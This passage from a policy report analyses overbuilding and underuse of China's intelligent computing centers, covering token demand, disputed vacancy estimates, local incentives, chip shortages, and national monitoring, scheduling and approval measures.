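Demand grew even faster. Daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose from about 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to about 500 trillion in June 2026, according to CAICT's services report and Li's *从1000亿到500万亿* (2026). Tokens are only a rough measure of computing, because better software can process each one with less computing. Most of the growth has also gone to a few companies. ByteDance's Doubao model handled over 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, when the national total was about 140 trillion.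 If the two counts use the same definition, ByteDance accounted for roughly 86 percent of the total, and a city's computing center could have received very little of the new demand.

### JPMorgan's 80 percent and the SemiAnalysis reply

A JPMorgan report, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, mentioned an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centers might be idle. Guancha objects that "data centers" include ordinary server hosting, cloud computing and supercomputing as well as AI centers. Low use of ordinary web servers is not evidence about demand for AI chips.

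The estimate also appears to count facilities without weighting them by size. If a country had 80 idle sites of 1 megawatt each and 20 busy sites of 50 megawatts each, 80 percent of its data centers would be idle, but only about 7 percent of its capacity. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the industry ministry's national rack occupancy of 71.4 percent, unless most of the installed equipment is idle.

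The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the broader idea that China's data centers are empty. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, excluding about 50 gigawatts of planned or announced projects. It finds that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15, which makes any national vacancy rate doubtful. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity and rents nearly all of its share. GDS and VNET, two landlords listed in the United States, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026.

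This is good evidence that large customers are filling large buildings. It is weaker evidence about public AI centers, because a customer may pay for space and power before its chips arrive, or run the chips at low load. Everlyn and colleagues concede that vacancy is high and that developers compete heavily on price. They say this is because the industry first built for many small customers, which left too much older space and too little for AI. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so it has some interest in showing that the usual estimates are poor.

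### Why local centers lack work

Local officials can meet their targets without finding customers. According to the September Huxiu article, local governments measure investment, racks, PFLOPS and progress against the plan, while companies track card-hours, cluster stability and the cost of processing a million tokens. The central government wants China to control its own computing supply, and officials can easily report a finished building as a contribution to that goal.

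The article counts 458 tenders for intelligent computing centers in 2024. By June 2026, more than 500 centers were in use and almost 400 more were planned or under construction. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes the same competition among towns and counties. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a computing park costing 100 billion yuan. The incentives are a plausible explanation for overbuilding, but neither article compares places that reward officials for construction with places that don't.

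Guancha argues that many cities also planned for the wrong work, expecting in 2023 and 2024 that customers would train large models when most companies wanted to adapt and run existing ones. CAICT's services report forecasts that inference, or running trained models, will grow from a minority of demand to over 70 percent. The timing is uncertain, because a footnote in the same report cites an IDC forecast that inference would already reach 72.6 percent of China's AI computing in 2025.

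Chips bought for training can usually run inference, but the center's owner then has to find many small customers and serve them reliably, instead of renting a whole cluster to one laboratory for months. According to CAICT, sellers usually price pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) by the server-month, and fine-tuning and inference by the card-hour. Inference customers also need quick answers, within about 50 milliseconds for a text conversation, and their demand rises and falls through the day.

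Small clusters can't compete for the largest training jobs either. CAICT reports that Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days to train Llama 3. A center with 1,000 of the same chips would need nearly two and a half years, even without failures. Small centers can handle fine-tuning, which makes up about 90 percent of training cases, but pretraining consumes 90 to 99 percent of the computing that goes into training a large model.

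Software is another obstacle, especially for centers with Chinese chips. Most AI developers work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the tools around it, so a customer may spend more on adapting a model to another chip than it saves on cheap computing. Poorly tuned software can also waste much of a chip's performance. When China Telecom's Guangdong branch adapted the software for a large DeepSeek model on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips, output per card rose 2.5- to 4.3-fold. Few small centers have the engineers to do such work.

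Distance from users is probably a smaller problem than it sounds. Zheng complained that places with cheap power lack customers and that the customers are in places short of power. But China Mobile's network in Hubei can link Wuhan to all eight national computing hubs in 10 milliseconds, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), republished by the People's Government of Hunan Province. That leaves most of the 50 milliseconds for a text conversation. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has attracted major technology companies with cheap power, government support and a location fairly near Beijing. A small western center without a fast network or a sales team is much worse off.

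### Too few advanced chips, too many idle ones

Zheng said in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." Banyuetan, a magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua, had described the problem in almost the same way in June and blamed a structural mismatch. Liang (2026) also reported shortages of advanced capacity while some lower- and mid-tier capacity went underused, in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*.

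So much capacity is idle because card-hours aren't interchangeable. A laboratory that needs 10,000 identical chips on one fast network can't simply rent ten centers with 1,000 chips each, particularly if the centers use different brands. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. The September Huxiu article estimates that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 against demand for at least 4.2 million. Some Chinese companies therefore rent computing abroad while centers at home are short of customers.

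Forecasts of a shortage are a poor argument for building another ordinary city center. In a report covered by China Science Daily in September 2026, IDC and Inspur predict that suppliers will be able to meet 71 percent of the world's AI computing demand in 2027, down from 79 percent in 2024. The forecast is global, and Inspur makes servers. Even if the forecast is right, the unmet demand may be for chips that a city can't buy or a cluster larger than it can afford.

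### Monitoring, shared scheduling and tighter approval

The government's first remedy is to track where the capacity is and how much of it is in use. By June 2026, a national system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen was monitoring 1.37 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity, about 72 percent of the total. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, said operators need data on location, workload and utilization before they can send jobs to the right machines.

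The monitoring system's coverage soon fell behind construction. TMTPost's *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) reported that the system covered 1.45 million of 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 59 percent, at the end of July. Monitored capacity had grown by 80,000 PFLOPS, while the implied national total had grown by about 550,000. Neither announcement gave a utilization rate, although the system collects the data needed to calculate one.

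To let platforms share scheduling, the 2025 interconnection plan gives each pool of capacity a standard code for its owner, industry, location, type and specification. Other platforms can use gateways to check whether the pool is free and common interfaces to send it jobs. The plan also calls for shared rules on measuring, pricing and trading capacity, since customers need to know what a card-hour from an unfamiliar center is worth.

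Several regional platforms already connect computing capacity across owners and provinces. Shenzhen's platform links more than 130 pools with over 17,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity, and a local startup used it to train a model on machines in Guizhou. Shanghai's had over 18,000 PFLOPS by July 2025, including capacity in Xinjiang and Hunan.

The commercial results are more modest. Wuxi's platform combined 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers, but CAICT reports only 17 corporate customers and 23.99 million yuan of sales for it. Those sales are less than the yearly operating cost of the 1,000-card center in the worked example. The 20 centers may also have customers outside the platform, so the sales don't measure their total use. For these platforms, CAICT also gives no utilization figures from before and after the centers joined, which are needed to test the policy.

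Scheduling might eventually help with large training jobs too. In a China Unicom trial, machines up to 300 kilometers apart trained a model with over 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster. The trial used a major operator's network and engineers, so small centers with mixed chips would probably do worse. Zheng suggested a simpler improvement: charging less at quiet times of day, which could help any center whose customers can wait.

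Tighter approval is meant to prevent another round of idle centers. In October 2025, the NDRC told planners to give the national hubs priority for new large and very large computing facilities and, in principle, to approve no new data centers of those sizes elsewhere. It also encouraged small, scattered and inefficient facilities to consolidate. The State Information Center likely issued the 2023 guidelines. Its Guo Mingjun described concentration in the hubs as a defining feature of the national network, which is quite different from encouraging cities across the country to build their own centers.

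The hubs had over 80 percent of intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026. The July figure was over 85 percent, but it also included three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply, so the increase doesn't prove that the rule moved any construction. The restriction also doesn't fit the problem well, because it applies to large projects while many of the underused centers are small, and because a hub location doesn't guarantee customers. In July 2026, builders in Qingyang, a hub city in Gansu, started work on a 5.1-billion-yuan center with 8,860 racks in its first phase.
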